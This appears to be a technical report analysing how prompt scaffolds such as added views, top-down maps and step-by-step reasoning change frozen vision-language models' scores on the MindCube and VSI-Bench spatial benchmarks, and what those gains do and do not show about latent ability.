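# Prompt scaffolds for spatial reasoning in frozen vision-language models: what they change and what the gains show

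## What a scaffold is and what it could reveal

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. To test how well VLMs reason about space, researchers might show one several photographs of a room and ask what stands to the left of a chair. Adding more views of the room, a floor plan, coordinates printed on the image or an instruction to reason in writing first can change the score, even though the model stays the same. A structured addition of this kind, meant to help the model reason, is called a scaffold. Whether a higher score with a scaffold means that the model could already do the task depends on what the scaffold did.

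*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents several versions of one question from MindCube, its benchmark of spatial questions. Four photographs show a white jar from the front, left, back and right, and each shows only part of the surroundings. The model must pick what is to the left of the jar from the viewpoint of the fourth photograph: a table with cups on it, a clothes rack, a bed sheet with a floral pattern or a white headboard.

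The direct-answer prompt requests only one option. A second version keeps the photographs and still requests only an option, but adds a top-down map on a ten-by-ten grid that lists the positions of the five objects and four cameras and the direction each camera faces. In a third version, the model has to make such a map itself, then reason step by step, and then choose an option. This prompt also names the five objects to put on the map, though all five already appear in the question and its options. The model tested, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, has the same weights in every version.

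### From image patches to an answer

The language model inside a VLM represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector (a long list of numbers), so images must also reach it as vectors. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels square and computes a vector for each. A second component, the merger, joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small network. The network outputs one vector, called a visual token, which is as long as the vector for a text token (2,048 numbers in the 3B model). Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 tokens.

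Other models compress images more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then reduces these to 256 tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. The model can reason about a small label or a distant object only if this compression preserves it.

The visual tokens then join the words of the question in the model's input, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the Qwen2.5-VL family. The language model attends to both and generates its reply one token at a time, adding each new token to the input before generating the next.

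A scaffold that adds images lengthens the input quickly. *CoVeR* (2026) reports 391 visual tokens per image for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL in its set-up, or 4,692 for twelve views. A scaffold that has the model write text before answering gives it more computation. A model that must answer at once has to choose an option within very few passes through its layers (the language model in the 3B version has 36 layers). If it writes a map first, each token of the map gets its own pass, and later passes can use the coordinates already written.

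A frozen model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, so only its input or the requested output changes. Developers also use "frozen" for parts of a model that stay fixed while others are trained. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage in which the vision encoder and the language model are frozen while the merger is trained. In the scaffold experiments, the whole model is frozen. The same input always gives the same probabilities over possible replies, so the model's score can change only because of the prompt or randomness in how the software picks tokens.

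### Input scaffolds and output scaffolds

An input scaffold is something the model receives, such as extra views, a map or coordinates printed on the image. An output scaffold is something the model must write before its answer, such as a map or a chain of reasoning. In one version of the jar question with a map, the researchers supply a ground-truth map built from the benchmark's annotations. This map is correct, and it may contain facts that the model would never have worked out from the photographs. In the other version, the model must write the map itself, using only the photographs, the question and its weights. If it puts the clothes rack in the wrong corner, the mistake carries over into its later reasoning.

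Output scaffolds grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, which was used from 2022 to make text-only language models write out intermediate steps before answering. Input scaffolds include Set-of-Mark prompting, which Jianwei Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It draws labelled marks on regions of a picture so that the model can refer to them. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among earlier ways of scaffolding an image.

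### Viewer-centred and world-centred space

A spatial question that uses the word "left" is ambiguous until it is clear whose left is meant. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, distinguishes egocentric (viewer-centred) descriptions, which locate objects relative to the observer, from allocentric (world-centred) ones, which locate them relative to other objects regardless of where the observer stands. *The Role of Temporal Order in Egocentric and Allocentric Spatial Representations* gives the example of a cup, which can be described as one metre from me or one metre from the book.

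Some descriptions that look world-centred depend on where the observer stands. Filimon points out that a window to the left of a door is to its right once the observer steps inside the house. Similarly, *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag that appears to the left of a man in the image but lies on the man's own right. Training data contains captions of both kinds, and they rarely state which viewpoint they use.

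The terms are also used inconsistently. *Allocentric Perceiver* counts a question asked from the man's perspective as allocentric, but under Filimon's definition it would be egocentric if the observer answers by imagining standing in the man's place. *Navigating space and the developing mind* criticizes similar inconsistency in research on human cognition, though it accepts maps and bird's-eye views as properly allocentric.

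The jar question needs both kinds of description. The supplied map is world-centred, and the question is viewer-centred, tied to the fourth camera. On the map that camera stands at (6, 5), just to the right of the jar at (5, 5), and faces left. The first coordinate grows to the right and the second grows downwards. Someone who faces left on a plan has the bottom of the plan on their left hand, which settles where everything goes:

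| Object | Position on the map | Offset from the jar | Place as seen by the fourth camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sheet with a floral pattern | (5, 8) | 3 down | Left of the jar |
| Clothes rack | (5, 2) | 3 up | Right of the jar |
| White headboard | (2, 5) | 3 left | Beyond the jar |
| Table with cups on it | (8, 5) | 3 right | Behind the camera |

The answer is the bed sheet. Given the map, the model needs only a subtraction and a quarter turn to find it. Without the map, the model must first work out the layout. For example, it must detect that the bed sheet lies beyond the jar in the third photograph and determine how the third camera is positioned relative to the fourth.

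### Chance level and percentage points

Chance level is the average score that random guessing would earn. It is 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions. For a test that mixes questions with different numbers of options, it is the average of one divided by the number of options, taken over all the questions. On the full MindCube benchmark, which is mixed, Wang, Yin and colleagues report 32.35% for random guessing and 33.02% for a baseline that uses answer frequencies. A score of 35% on MindCube is therefore barely better than guessing, though it would be ten points above chance on a test with only four-option questions.

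A rough formula helps interpret such scores. If a model can work out a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*, where *c* is the chance level. On a four-option test, a score of 40% corresponds to *k* = 20%. But real models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question will average 33% without working out any answers, and one that keeps mistaking the camera's left for the man's left can score below chance.

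This report gives differences between scores in percentage points. A rise from 30% to 36% is a gain of six percentage points, although it is a 20% gain relative to the starting score.

### Elicitation and latent ability

A latent ability is one that a model's fixed weights support but ordinary prompting does not reveal. Elicitation means getting the model to show it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. The definition also requires the behaviour to hold across similar questions and small rewordings of the prompt.

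For scaffolds, that distinction needs a further condition, because a prompt can also produce a correct reply by containing the answer. A test of spatial reasoning should give a model no credit for repeating an answer from its prompt, since this shows only that the model can read.

Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities face a related problem, though they worry mostly about missing an ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how the testers elicited it, is a claim about one testing configuration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. With spatial scaffolds, there is an equal danger of crediting the model with work that the prompt did.

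### Four ways a scaffold can raise a score

A scaffold may simply add information. The ground-truth map does this, as do extra views that show something the original photographs missed. When the supplied map leads the model to the bed sheet, the success is some evidence that the model can turn a map into a view, but no evidence that it can build the map itself.

*Allocentric Perceiver* goes further. It uses other vision models to estimate the objects' 3D positions, and ordinary code then rotates the coordinates into the frame of the man, or of whatever object the question uses as its reference point. The VLM receives the result as text, without the images. To decide whether the bag is behind the man, it only has to check whether one number is negative. The VLM's weights stay frozen, but code outside it performs the change of viewpoint that made the question hard.

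Other scaffolds make the existing information easier to read without adding to it. Kaesberg and colleagues use puzzles in which the model must find a path across a board. They mark the start and exit, number the rows and columns, print coordinates inside the cells and finally replace the symbols with words, while keeping the layout, rules and solution fixed. If a model plans better on the annotated board, a plausible reading is that it had some latent ability to plan, which a real weakness in perception had hidden. Kaesberg and colleagues present their scaffolds as diagnostic interventions built on the known structure of these puzzles, and don't claim to offer a general prompting method. The line between clarifying information and adding it is also blurry, since a coordinate printed in a cell spares the model counting that may well be part of what a vision test is meant to measure.

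Written steps, the third source of gain, provide the clearest evidence of a latent ability. When the model draws its own map and reasons over it, whatever it writes about the room comes from its weights and the original input, and the scaffold mainly allows more computation. If accuracy rises for that reason, the weights already supported the better answer, but the direct-answer prompt allowed too little computation to reach it. The latent ability may still differ from the one being tested. A model could place a floral bed sheet near a headboard because bedrooms usually look like that, and its written steps might state this background knowledge while making little use of the photographs.

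Finally, a scaffold can change how the model guesses or how it formats its answers. If "no" is the correct answer to 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always replies "yes" scores 40%. If a longer prompt makes it always reply "no", it scores 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points without any spatial reasoning. Formatting can have effects of similar size. A scoring program that looks for a lettered option will mark "the bed" wrong even when the bed is the correct answer, and a prompt with stricter instructions recovers the point. That gain reflects something the model could already do, but it doesn't come from the map or the reasoning that accompanied the stricter instructions.

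A single prompt can do several of these things at once. Compared with the direct-answer version of the jar question, the version that asks for a map introduces a coordinate system, tells the model to merge the four views into one scene, gives it room to reason in writing and changes the format of the reply. If accuracy rose, we would not know which of these changes caused it.

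## Interpolated views, maps and written reasoning in MindCube

The jar question comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared one frozen model's scores with eight kinds of prompt. Of the seven that contained a scaffold, four raised the score by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points, two barely changed it and one lowered it to about the level of guessing.

### What MindCube asks

MindCube has 21,154 multiple-choice questions about 3,268 images, in three settings that differ in how the camera moves. In Rotation (1,081 questions), the camera turns in place, usually a quarter turn at a time, so consecutive photographs may not overlap. In Among (18,204 questions), the camera moves around a central object such as the jar, and each of four photographs shows that object in front of a different neighbour. In Around (1,869 questions), the camera views a short row of objects from different sides,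 and from some sides the nearer objects hide the others.

Annotators recorded where the objects stood, and a program used these records to fill in templates for the questions and wrong answer options. The ground-truth maps come from the same records. Five people each answered all 1,050 questions in a smaller version, MindCube-Tiny. They averaged 94.55%, and the lowest score was 94.20%. On the full benchmark, the best of 17 models, DeepSeek-VL2-Small, scored 47.62%.

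Some of the differences between models' scores probably have little to do with spatial reasoning. One group of questions describes a turn followed by a step forward and, in the published examples, asks whether this would bring the viewer closer to some object, yes or no. DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 87.13% on this group and InternVL2-8B scored 7.36%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Most likely, one answer is correct far more often than the other, and each model tends to give one of them. A scaffold could change that tendency.

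The scaffold experiment uses MindCube-Tiny, which has 600 Among, 250 Around and 200 Rotation questions. Among questions make up 57% of MindCube-Tiny but 86% of the full benchmark, so overall scores on the two are not directly comparable.

### Eight prompts for one frozen model

The model throughout is Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. Two of the prompts use view interpolation, inserting one or two intermediate images between each photograph and the next, and between the last and the first, so the jar question has eight or twelve images. Wang and colleagues took the extra images from the source recordings where they could, and otherwise made them with Stable Virtual Camera, an image-generating model.

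Two more prompts supply the ground-truth map as text, one asking for an immediate answer and the other for reasoning first. The fifth scaffold is reasoning alone, which MindCube calls free-form reasoning. In the last two, the model draws its own map and then reasons; the map is either "plain", with objects only, or "augmented", with the cameras as well. MindCube does not test frozen models on drawing a map and answering at once, because models tended to include reasoning in this task even when told not to. The frozen results therefore show only what drawing a map adds to reasoning.

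The paper gives percentages, which convert exactly into numbers of correct answers:

| Prompt | Overall | Correct of 1,050 | Rotation (of 200) | Among (of 600) | Around (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37.81% | 397 | 68 | 216 | 113 |
| One added view per gap | 37.90% | 398 | 71 | 224 | 103 |
| Two added views per gap | 37.81% | 397 | 71 | 219 | 107 |
| Ground-truth map, direct answer | 32.00% | 336 | 70 | 183 | 83 |
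| Reasoning | 40.48% | 425 | 64 | 216 | 145 |
| Own augmented map, then reasoning | 40.57% | 426 | 42 | 258 | 126 |
| Own plain map, then reasoning | 41.33% | 434 | 50 | 238 | 146 |
| Ground-truth map, then reasoning | 41.43% | 435 | 74 | 250 | 111 |
| Expected from guessing | about 32.7% | about 343 | 73 | 194 | 77 |

The last row gives the chance level for the smaller set, calculated by weighting the full benchmark's chance level for each setting by that setting's share of the smaller set's questions. It is slightly higher than the full benchmark's overall chance level of 32.35%.

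With 1,050 questions, the sampling margin on a single score is about three percentage points either way, or about 31 questions. All the gains in the table are close to that size. Because every prompt used the same questions, a paired test could detect smaller differences than this margin suggests. Such a test counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

### Where the extra correct answers came from

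With reasoning, the model answered 28 more questions correctly overall, with 32 more in Around, no change in Among and four fewer in Rotation. The Around gain is nearly 13 percentage points, about twice the sampling margin for a set of 250 questions, so it is probably not due to chance. But Around makes up less than a quarter of the test, so the gain does not show that reasoning helps this model with spatial tasks in general. Chain of thought has also lowered a larger, 7B model's score on MindCube.

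With the ground-truth map and reasoning, the model answers 38 more questions correctly than with the direct prompt. It gains 34 in Among and six in Rotation, and loses two in Around. The experiment's two best-known results, that reasoning helps and that reasoning over a map helps, therefore reflect gains on different questions.

Drawing an augmented map before reasoning produced only one more correct answer overall than reasoning alone, because losses of 19 in Around and 22 in Rotation nearly offset a gain of 42 in Among. Drawing a plain map produced nine more, with gains of 22 in Among and one in Around and a loss of 14 in Rotation.

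Because these shifts are large and go in opposite directions, the ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. On MindCube-Tiny, the ground-truth map with reasoning ranks first. If the three settings counted equally, reasoning alone would rank first with 42.0%, and the augmented map would score slightly below the direct answer. If the settings were weighted as in the full benchmark, the augmented map would rank first with about 42.5%.

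When the model drew its own augmented map, it got 42 of 200 Rotation questions right, whereas guessing would get about 73. A model that failed to understand the scene should do no worse than guessing, so either it made a consistent error, such as turning the wrong way, or many replies contained no option that the scoring program could recognise. The second explanation is plausible because both map-drawing replies printed in the appendix depart from the requested layout and leave a placeholder unfilled.

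### Reading a map

Getting from the map to an answer requires a quarter turn from the direction the camera faces. If a camera faces (*f*ₓ, *f*ᵧ) on a grid whose second coordinate grows downwards, its left is (*f*ᵧ, −*f*ₓ). The fourth camera in the jar question faces (−1, 0), so its left is (0, 1), straight down the map towards the bed sheet.

With the same map, the correct answer is the headboard for the first camera, the clothes rack for the second and the table for the third. A model that took "left" to mean the left side of the map, without rotating the map to match each camera's view, would answer "the headboard" for all three.

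Since the maps and questions come from the same annotations, a model that could apply this rule should do very well with the map. The frozen model scored 41.43% with the map and reasoning. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it worked out about 13% of the questions, compared with about 8% with the direct prompt. The model could make little use of a correct map, so lacking one was clearly not its only problem.

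With the map and a direct answer, the score fell to 32.00%, about 61 fewer correct answers than with the direct prompt and no map. Wang and colleagues conclude that structure is not enough without reasoning, and the model did get 99 more answers right when the map prompt also asked for reasoning, which fits that view. On the jar question, though, the model chose the bed sheet in both map conditions, and its printed reply to the prompt that asked for reasoning contains only the chosen option. If many replies looked like this, something other than written reasoning helped raise the score.

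The reply in the reasoning-only condition is also correct, but it describes only the fourth photograph. The model identified something like a bed to the left of the jar and picked the bed sheet. It didn't combine the four views, which is the skill MindCube is meant to test.

### The maps the model drew

The model answered the jar question wrongly in both map-drawing conditions, choosing the table with cups. *MindCube* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, prints the model's augmented map in full. The prompt asked for a ten-by-ten grid, but the model put the jar at (150, 446) and the bed sheet at (0, 317), which look like pixel positions in a photograph. It put all four cameras at (0, 0), facing left. The clothes rack, table and headboard were all above the jar on this map, although in the room the jar has a different object on each of its four sides. The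 plain map contained only the jar and the table.

To score such maps, a program first compares pairs of objects. For each pair it records whether the second object lies mainly up, down, left or right of the first, according to whether the vertical or the horizontal distance is larger. (Two further labels cover objects at almost the same spot.) Directional similarity, *S*_dir, is the share of these relations that the drawn map gets right, counting only objects that appear on both maps. Facing similarity, *S*_face, is the share of objects with a known orientation that the drawn map turns the right way. Overall similarity combines them:

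*S* = 0.7 × *S*_dir + 0.3 × *S*_face

A good map may be rotated relative to the ground truth, so the program tries several rotations and keeps the best match. If every pairwise relation between objects is correct under one rotation, the map is isomorphic to the ground truth. The isomorphic rate is the share of maps that pass this test.

| | Augmented map | Plain map |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 92.57% | 94.95% |
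| Directional similarity | 43.57% | 28.29% |
| Facing similarity | 68.75% | 58.78% |
| Overall similarity | 51.12% | 37.44% |
| Isomorphic rate | 0.10% | 7.43% |
| Accuracy on the questions | 40.57% | 41.33% |

An isomorphic rate of 0.10% is one map in 1,050, and 7.43% is 78 maps. (A chart in the conference version shows 11.45% and 16.64% instead, which conflicts with its own text.)

The isomorphic test is stricter than it sounds. A perfect map of the jar scene fails if the bed sheet is moved one cell closer to the jar, from (5, 8) to (5, 7), even though everything is still on the correct side of the jar. On the ground-truth map, the headboard is equally far to the left of the bed sheet and above it, and the program counts such ties as vertical. After the move, the horizontal distance is larger, so "up" becomes "left".

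Directional similarity is a more lenient measure, but it is also low. Placing objects at random would get about a quarter of the directions right even before the program looked for the best rotation, so the plain maps' 28.29% shows almost no knowledge of the layout. Yet accuracy was higher with the plain maps, so the maps themselves are unlikely to have produced most of the right answers. The prompt may have helped by making the model write more about the objects before it chose an answer, or by changing which options it tended to choose.

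### What else changed between the prompts

Adding views changes the question's text as well as the images. The question describes the camera's path from one numbered image to another, and the fourth photograph of the jar becomes image 7 or image 10. The model has to find the right picture in a longer series before it can benefit from the new ones. A null result might mean that the extra views were useless, or that the added difficulty of finding the right image offset their benefit.

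The map-drawing prompts include a list of objects, which the reasoning-only prompt lacks. The list doesn't hint at the answer to the jar question, but listing the other objects in the scene could hint at the answer to a yes-or-no question about one rubbish bin. The plain map's nine-question advantage over reasoning could therefore come partly from the list.

It is also unclear whether the model saw any photographs when it received the ground-truth map. The paper's summary of the conditions lists only the map and the question as input, but the sample prompts for those conditions include all four photographs and an instruction to examine them. If the photographs were included, adding a correct map lowered the direct-answer score from 37.81% to 32.00%. If they were not, that drop also includes the effect of removing the photographs, and the model scored 41.43% with reasoning from text alone.

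Wang and colleagues tested one wording change themselves by removing the labels that identify the photographs as front, left, back and right views, which could let a model infer part of the layout from words alone. The direct score changed little, from 397 correct answers to 405, but the gain from reasoning shrank from 28 answers to six. Reasoning still gained 27 answers on Around, but now lost 18 on Among and three on Rotation. The augmented map's gain over the direct answer fell from 29 to four, and the gain from the ground-truth map with reasoning fell from 38 to 22. Only the plain map's gain rose, from 37 to 43. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that map-then-reason matters more without the verbal shortcut. In the other three conditions, much of the gain depended on the labels.

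A second baseline in the appendix adds to the uncertainty. For the longer tests of added views, the researchers dropped Rotation, because its recordings could not supply enough intermediate images. That leaves 850 questions, and the main table implies a direct score of 38.7% on them (329 correct). The appendix gives 43.76%, or 372 correct, and does not explain the difference. The other conditions that appear in both places are higher in the appendix too, by uneven amounts:

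| Prompt, without Rotation | Implied by main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 43.76% |
| One added view per gap | 38.5% | 46.47% |
| Two added views per gap | 38.4% | 45.53% |
| Reasoning | 42.5% | 45.53% |
| Own plain map, then reasoning | 45.2% | 47.41% |

In the main table, adding one view slightly lowers the score on these questions, while reasoning raises it by 3.8 percentage points. In the appendix, adding one view raises the score by 2.7 points and reasoning by 1.8. The two runs should be the same comparison, but they disagree on which scaffold helps more. Differences in software settings, image size or answer extraction could be responsible. The unexplained five-point shift in the baseline is larger than any of these gains.

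### Added views in larger models

On the same two settings, Wang and colleagues added up to seven views per gap and tried other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next size up from the 3B model, scored 37.8% with no added views, 34.9% with one, 35.6% with two and 45.3% with three. Its score peaked at 47.4% with four, a gain of 9.6 points over no added views, or about 82 questions, which is far more than any scaffold gave the 3B model. The score stayed above 46% with five, six and seven views.

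This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that visual continuity offers little benefit. It is also hard to explain, because if smoother transitions helped the model follow the camera, one or two extra views should have helped at least a little. A sudden change in how the model handled long inputs, or in which options it preferred, could explain the jump just as well. Counting the model's answers by option would help to distinguish between these explanations.

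The pattern did not hold for other models. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the next generation, scored between 33.8% and 37.6% with no clear trend. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 38.94% with one added view to 36.00% with seven, and GPT-5 fell from 46.59% to 42.35%. More views made these two worse, but neither series includes a score for the original photographs alone, so they don't show whether the first added view helped. In *SpatialOPSD* (2026), GPT-5's scores on the two settings combine to about 47%, close to its score with one added view, though differences in prompting could hide a small effect.

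### Maps drawn as pictures

A model given a map as coordinates has to imagine the layout from numbers. Wang and colleagues also tested a map drawn as an image of a grid. Given the ground-truth map in this form, the 3B model scored 42.10%, against 41.43% for the text map with reasoning, a difference of seven correct answers.

In the other version, the model wrote coordinates, a plotting program drew them, and the model received the drawing before answering. It scored 43.13%, the highest result for the frozen 3B model on the full set of 1,050 questions and 1.8 points above its score with its own plain text map. Since the drawing contained only what the model had written, the gain may mean that the model reads a layout more easily from a picture. It may also come from the second conversation turn or the new instructions that the procedure added.

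The three setting scores combine to 42.85%, not the reported 43.13%, and the Rotation score of 32.75% would mean 65.5 correct answers out of 200. Averaging over repeated runs might explain the fractional count. The paper describes picture maps as consistently better than text maps, but the supplied picture lowered Rotation from 37.00% to 31.50%, and the model's own drawing lowered Around from 58.40% to 55.06%.

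### What training added

Training changed the 3B model's score much more than prompting did. After training on 10,000 questions and answers, without maps or reasoning, it scored 52.67% when answering directly. It gave 156 more correct answers than the frozen model did, about four times the best gain from a prompt in the main table. When trained to draw a plain map and then reason, it scored 57.81%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and valid formatting, raised this to 61.33%.

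These gains are uneven too. On Rotation questions, the three trained versions scored 34.50%, 36.50% and 29.50%, compared with about 36% for guessing. The model learned to answer Among and Around questions, but it may have learned patterns in the templates in addition to anything it learned about space.

One such regularity inflated the results in an alternative version of the training. In a four-neighbour Among scene, the ground-truth map always has the central object at (5, 5) and the others at (5, 8), (2, 5), (5, 2) and (8, 5). The sample prompt for mapping the jar scene lists the five objects in this order. A trained model could copy the names into the five positions and produce a perfect map without using the photographs. When the training maps kept a fixed object order, the model trained only to draw plain maps reached an isomorphic rate of 89.05%, against 45.52% with shuffled objects.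 Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 70.67%, more than nine points above the shuffled version. Wang and colleagues treat the shuffled results as the main ones because a fixed order gives the model a pattern to exploit.

A good map did not guarantee that the model would use it. In one printed reply, the trained model reproduces the jar map perfectly. The reply then describes the first photograph as showing the jar in front of the table, although the map places the clothes rack behind the jar from that viewpoint, and the final answer is wrong.

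Training only the language model raised the direct score to 51.43%, while training only the vision encoder left it at 37.81%. The researchers suggest that the encoder already captured enough of the scene but the language model did not know how to use it. That offers some hope that prompting could bring out the ability, but the experiment doesn't show whether the language model learned to use visual information better or just learned how MindCube's questions are built.

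### Scores of newer models

The 3B model is small and dates from early 2025. On MindCube-Tiny, *SpatialOPSD* reports 56.3% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both also from 2025, but only 29.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score highest on the Rotation setting (94.5% and 93.0%), where training barely helped the 3B model, and lowest on the Among setting (38.2% and 60.7%).

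Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.63% on Around, while *SpatialOPSD* reports 68.4%. The first figure appears in a table for the full benchmark and the second is for the smaller set, but a 27-point gap probably also reflects how the model was run. Wang and colleagues' overall figure of 47.59% for GPT-5 is also doubtful, because their scores for the three settings, weighted by the number of questions, average 37.9%.

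Several groups have since tested exploration and tool-based methods on MindCube. *Spatial Harness* (2026), which builds an estimate of the scene in a physics engine for the model to query, reports scores from 55.33% to 72.67% for four models, including 59.62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. These scores include the tool's contribution, so they are not comparable with scores for direct answers. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports a higher score, 85.7%, for SenseNova-SI, a family of models specially trained on a large collection of spatial data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard, says frontier models still score far below the human score of about 95%.

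Unlike the 3B model, the strongest current models may reason at length before giving what looks like a direct answer. *S-Mind* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking at low effort and accepted replies that were only an option letter. To measure what a reasoning scaffold adds to these models, a tester would have to turn off the built-in reasoning or at least hold it constant across prompts.

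## Asking a model to map a room from video

Map prompting for video predates MindCube. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro draw a map of the scene before answering, and its accuracy on one kind of question rose from 46% to 56%.

VSI-Bench has eight kinds of question. Some are multiple choice, such as picking the order in which objects first appear, and others ask for a number, such as the area of a room. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score of the 15 models in the study. The researchers had it explain 163 of its wrong answers. They attributed some of the errors to misrecognised objects and faulty language or logic, but about 71% to spatial reasoning, which led them to try asking a model to map the room.

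### The map prompt and its fifty questions

The prompt lists object categories and asks the model to locate the centre of every instance of each category on a ten-by-ten grid that represents the whole scene. The model writes this map as category names followed by coordinates, then uses it to answer the question. The list contains only objects that the question already mentions, so it gives the model no extra information, whereas MindCube's lists can include other objects.

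Yang and colleagues tested this on relative distance only. A typical question asks whether a microwave, a trash can, a pillow or a plant is closest to the shoe rack, measuring from the closest point of each object. Guessing among the four would score 25%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.8% on the full set of these questions without seeing any video.

| Condition | Accuracy | Correct of 50 (inferred) |
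|---|---|---|
| No map | 46% | 23 |
| Own map, 10 × 10 | 56% | 28 |
| Own map, 20 × 20 | 54% | 27 |
| Ground-truth map, 10 × 10 | 66% | 33 |
| Ground-truth map, 20 × 20 | 78% | 39 |

The figure of 50 questions is inferred. VSI-Bench has a small version with 50 questions of each kind, and the score without a map matches Gemini 1.5 Pro's relative-distance score on that version. The same is true of two other models tested with maps. Every score in the experiment is also a multiple of two points, as it would be with 50 questions.

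With so few questions, the sampling margin on a single score is about ±14 points. A paired comparison is more sensitive, but the model's own map raised the number of correct answers by only five. Even if it corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and any spoiled answers would weaken the evidence further. The smaller ground-truth map raised the number by ten, which passes the usual 5% test if the map spoiled no more than five answers. The larger one raised it by 16, which passes regardless of how many answers it spoiled.

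Scores on the small version can also give a misleading ranking of models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter model, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro there on relative distance, 48% to 46%, but trailed it by almost 14 points on the full benchmark.

Of the other two models, LLaVA-Video-72B improved from 36% to 42% when using its own map, which is three more correct answers (the paper's text has 8% for this gain). LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 40% to 32%, or four fewer correct answers, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's poorer maps. Across all three models, the net gain is four correct answers out of 150.

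The comparison is also confounded by a difference in the prompts. The standard prompt for Gemini asks directly for the option's letter, while the map condition gives the model more room to write before answering. Gemini's scores can also shift with changes that have no spatial content. Its average over all eight tasks rose from 48.8% to 50.9% when the researchers included the same video twice.

### Limits of a correct map

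Gemini 1.5 Pro still missed 17 of the 50 questions when given the smaller ground-truth map, but some of those errors may have occurred because the map gives only the centres of objects, while the questions are about the distance between their closest points. For example, the near end of a long sofa can be beside the shoe rack even if the sofa's centre is far away.

Rounding also loses information. In a room six metres across, each cell of the ten-by-ten grid is 60 centimetres wide, but the benchmark accepts questions whose options differ in distance by as little as 15 centimetres in rooms of up to 40 square metres. Halving the cell width produced six more correct answers, which fits this explanation. It did not help with the model's own maps, presumably because their errors were larger than a cell.

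### Near and far objects

To measure the quality of the maps, the researchers had the models map all the relevant categories in a scene. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one grid unit of the distance on the ground-truth map. The last column below gives the calculated rate at which randomly scattered points would pass the same test.

| True distance in grid units | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | LLaVA-Video-7B | Random points |
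|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.1 | 64% | 59% | 50% | about 16% |
| 2.1–3.3 | 48% | 45% | 43% | about 23% |
| 3.3–4.4 | 35% | 42% | 34% | about 27% |
| 4.4–5.5 | 35% | 30% | 29% | about 28% |
| 5.5–6.6 | 28% | 15% | 19% | about 26% |
| 6.6–7.8 | 12% | 23% | 18% | about 22% |
| 7.8–8.9 | 6% | 16% | 14% | about 17% |
| 8.9–10.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 10% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forms a series of local models of a space rather than one unified global model. Gemini's maps are indeed much better than chance for neighbouring objects, but they do worse than random points for pairs more than 6.6 units apart. A worse-than-random result suggests a consistent error, such as drawing the whole room too small.

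A map can have the right shape but shrink every distance by a fifth. Two objects that are really two units apart then appear 1.6 apart and pass the test, but two that are nine units apart appear 7.2 apart and fail. The shrinking doesn't change which object is closest, so a model could still answer the relative-distance questions correctly from a map that fails this test on every distant pair.

### Step-by-step prompts in words

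The same study tried three ways of making Gemini 1.5 Pro reason in words. For chain of thought, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question. For self-consistency, they ran that prompt five times and took the most common answer. For tree of thought, they had the model draft three plans and vote for one, then write three answers and vote again.

Chain of thought and tree-of-thought each lowered the average over the eight tasks by about 4%, and self-consistency lowered it by 1.1%. Scores rose for order of appearance and absolute distance but fell by 8% to 21% for object size and room size. On 500 questions from VideoMME, a general video benchmark, chain of thought raised the score from 77.2% to 79.8%. Yang and colleagues conclude that such prompts harm spatial reasoning.

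The size questions are an unusual test of reasoning, though, because the model must estimate a number and is scored on how close it gets. An estimate of 122 centimetres for a 100-centimetre table earns 60%. Writing out steps can multiply small errors. In one printed reply, the model estimates that a bathroom is two toilets wide and three long, puts a toilet's width at 40 centimetres, and calculates an area of about one square metre.

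The paper's comparison of words, which hurt performance, with maps, which help, is also uneven, because the averages for words cover eight tasks and the map result covers only one. The model writes its map as text too, so the experiment doesn't compare language with imagery.

### Why a supplied map helped here but not in MindCube

In MindCube, the 3B model's performance fell to about the level of guessing when it was given a ground-truth map and answered directly. Here, a ground-truth map added 20 to 32 points. No experiment has varied the differences between the two tests one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

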